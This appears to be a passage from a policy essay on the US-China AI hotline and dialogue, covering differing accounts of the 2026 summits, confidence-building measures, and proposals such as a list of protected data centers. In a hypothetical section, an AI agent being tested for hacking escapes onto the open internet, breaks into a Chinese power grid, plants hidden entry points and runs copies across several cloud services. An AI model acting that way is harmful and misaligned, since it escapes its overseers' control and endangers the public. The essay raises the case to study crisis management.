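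The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. Bessent expected it to cover ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a more detailed list, including shared risk levels, the events each side must report, the deadline for reporting them, and consequences for failing to do so. It also called for more countries to be involved. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has ruled out any "drift toward global governance", whereas China's Foreign Ministry wants the UN to be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

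### Did the November exchange happen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and talked about AI. It is unclear whether that was the promised exchange. As of November 17, the governments had announced no separate date for one. On November 24, Gilad Abiri still wrote in Caixin that the next dialogue was set for that month. Neither government appears to have reported a separate session by early December.

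Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed on AI differ. Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions, the dialogue or the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that doesn't appear in the other two accounts.

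If Bessent is right, the leaders extended a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That would be useful, but it would not stop a person from ordering the sabotage of a data center. Nothing published from Shenzhen specifies who will answer the AI channel or when to use it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

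### Confidence-building, not arms control

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) argues that critics should judge these steps by whether they make each side less opaque to the other and accidental escalation less likely. She thinks both governments have a reason to want this, since each sees AI as a source of military advantage but worries about what it could do to decisions on nuclear weapons. She would not judge the steps as arms control, because the agreement does not slow either country's AI, change the balance between them, or provide any way to verify or enforce a promise.

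This is a fair standard, and it makes the September agreement look better. A hotline can be useful without ending a race, just as the 1972 agreement was useful without limiting the size of either navy. The standard also shows that a hotline can help with accidents and mistaken blame but can do little about preventive war. In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because it correctly foresees its own weakness. Better communication would not remove that motive and might even strengthen it.

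Abiri has a different objection, that incident reporting works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next round to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such requirements would prevent some accidents, but they move toward regulation, which Trump has resisted.

Even for handling accidents, the channel lacks basic parts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert. Christopher LaRoche, quoted there from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side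 would give. According to Huxiu, the two sides also disagree over who decides whether a threat is serious, and China has not clearly named an office to take the calls.

Finance and trade officials built this channel, and a Treasury official reached at night about a runaway AI agent could do little except call someone else. The naval officers who ran the 1972 agreement had authority over the ships involved. For cyber incidents, the United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use their nuclear risk reduction centers, which are staffed day and night.

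### A blackout caused by an AI agent

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills when the agent gets onto the open internet, as has already happened. It reaches the control system of a Chinese provincial grid and shuts down several substations, cutting power to three million people on a winter night. Within two hours, Chinese investigators trace the traffic to the company's servers, but the company hasn't noticed anything.

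| | The United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Say | "We are checking, and will call back within the hour" | What failed, when, and where the traffic came from |
| Prove | That the agent acted without government orders, and that it has stopped | That the outage is real and the trace is sound |
| Do | Find the company, shut the agent down, preserve its records | Delay retaliation and public accusations for a few hours |

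Denying responsibility at once would be a mistake, however tempting, because the American who takes China's hotline call may not be one of the few officials who know about covert operations. If the denial turned out to be false, China would have no reason to believe the next one. Someone with access to those secrets has to check first, so the United States has to arrange that access before any crisis.

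Washington must also be able to find an engineer at the company who can stop the agent at any hour. If copies are running on several cloud services, all of them have to stop. Meanwhile, Chinese leaders will be asking whether the blackout is the first move in a war over Taiwan. Any unusual American military activity nearby would do great damage, so the Pentagon needs to hear about the call as quickly as the Treasury does.

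Proof is the hardest part. The company's records would show the agent's instructions, but China would suspect that Americans had edited them, so evidence that China can check for itself is better. The Americans could announce the exact minute the traffic will stop, and list every password the agent stole and every hidden entry point it left in the grid. An attacker would be very reluctant to reveal these, because it would lose its access.

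Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese officials are initially 75 percent sure the attack was deliberate. An innocent government would always deny it, and a guilty one would deny it 95 percent of the time, so a bare denial lowers their suspicion only to 74 percent. Now suppose an innocent government would hand over a list of the entry points 80 percent of the time and a guilty one only 10 percent. If the Americans hand over the list, suspicion falls to 27 percent, which might be enough to justify waiting until morning. But the list could also expose software flaws that American intelligence wants to keep for its own use, and someone would have to overrule the agency that held them.

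To get help, China must describe the failure to the country it suspects of causing it, without revealing so much about its grid that the next attack becomes easier. It must also restrain its own hackers, who have footholds in American utilities and might be expected to retaliate in kind. If people die in the cold, China will find it much harder to hold back public accusations.

If somebody downloaded an open Chinese AI model, ran it as an agent on rented machines, and caused a blackout in Texas, the Chinese government might not know who was responsible and might have no company to order to stop. Its denial of involvement would then be true but almost impossible to prove.

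The two governments could rehearse all of this without trusting each other much. They could exchange the names of duty officers, agree on a form for the first message and test the line every week. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has similarly suggested that cooperation could start with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. A yearly private review of past incidents, on the naval model, would give both sides a reason to report small incidents honestly.

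### The limit nobody has written down

Neither of the September texts mentions sabotage or attacks on data centers. No published American or Chinese statement appears to specify which acts against an AI project would count as war. Either government may have warned the other in private, as Washington warned Moscow about sabotage. Both may also prefer ambiguity, for the same reasons NATO does.

A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan offers a precedent for more explicit limits. It bars each country from attacking the other's nuclear installations, and the two have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, even though they fought at Kargil in 1999. The agreement doesn't require either country to trust the other's intentions or stop building weapons.

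A similar promise not to attack large AI data centers would reveal little, since satellites can already see most of them. It would also fit the limit against physical destruction, which is the one most likely to hold without an agreement. But each side would suspect the other of leaving its most important site off the list. The promise also would not cover quiet sabotage of training runs unless the two governments agreed to ban it and found a way to detect it.
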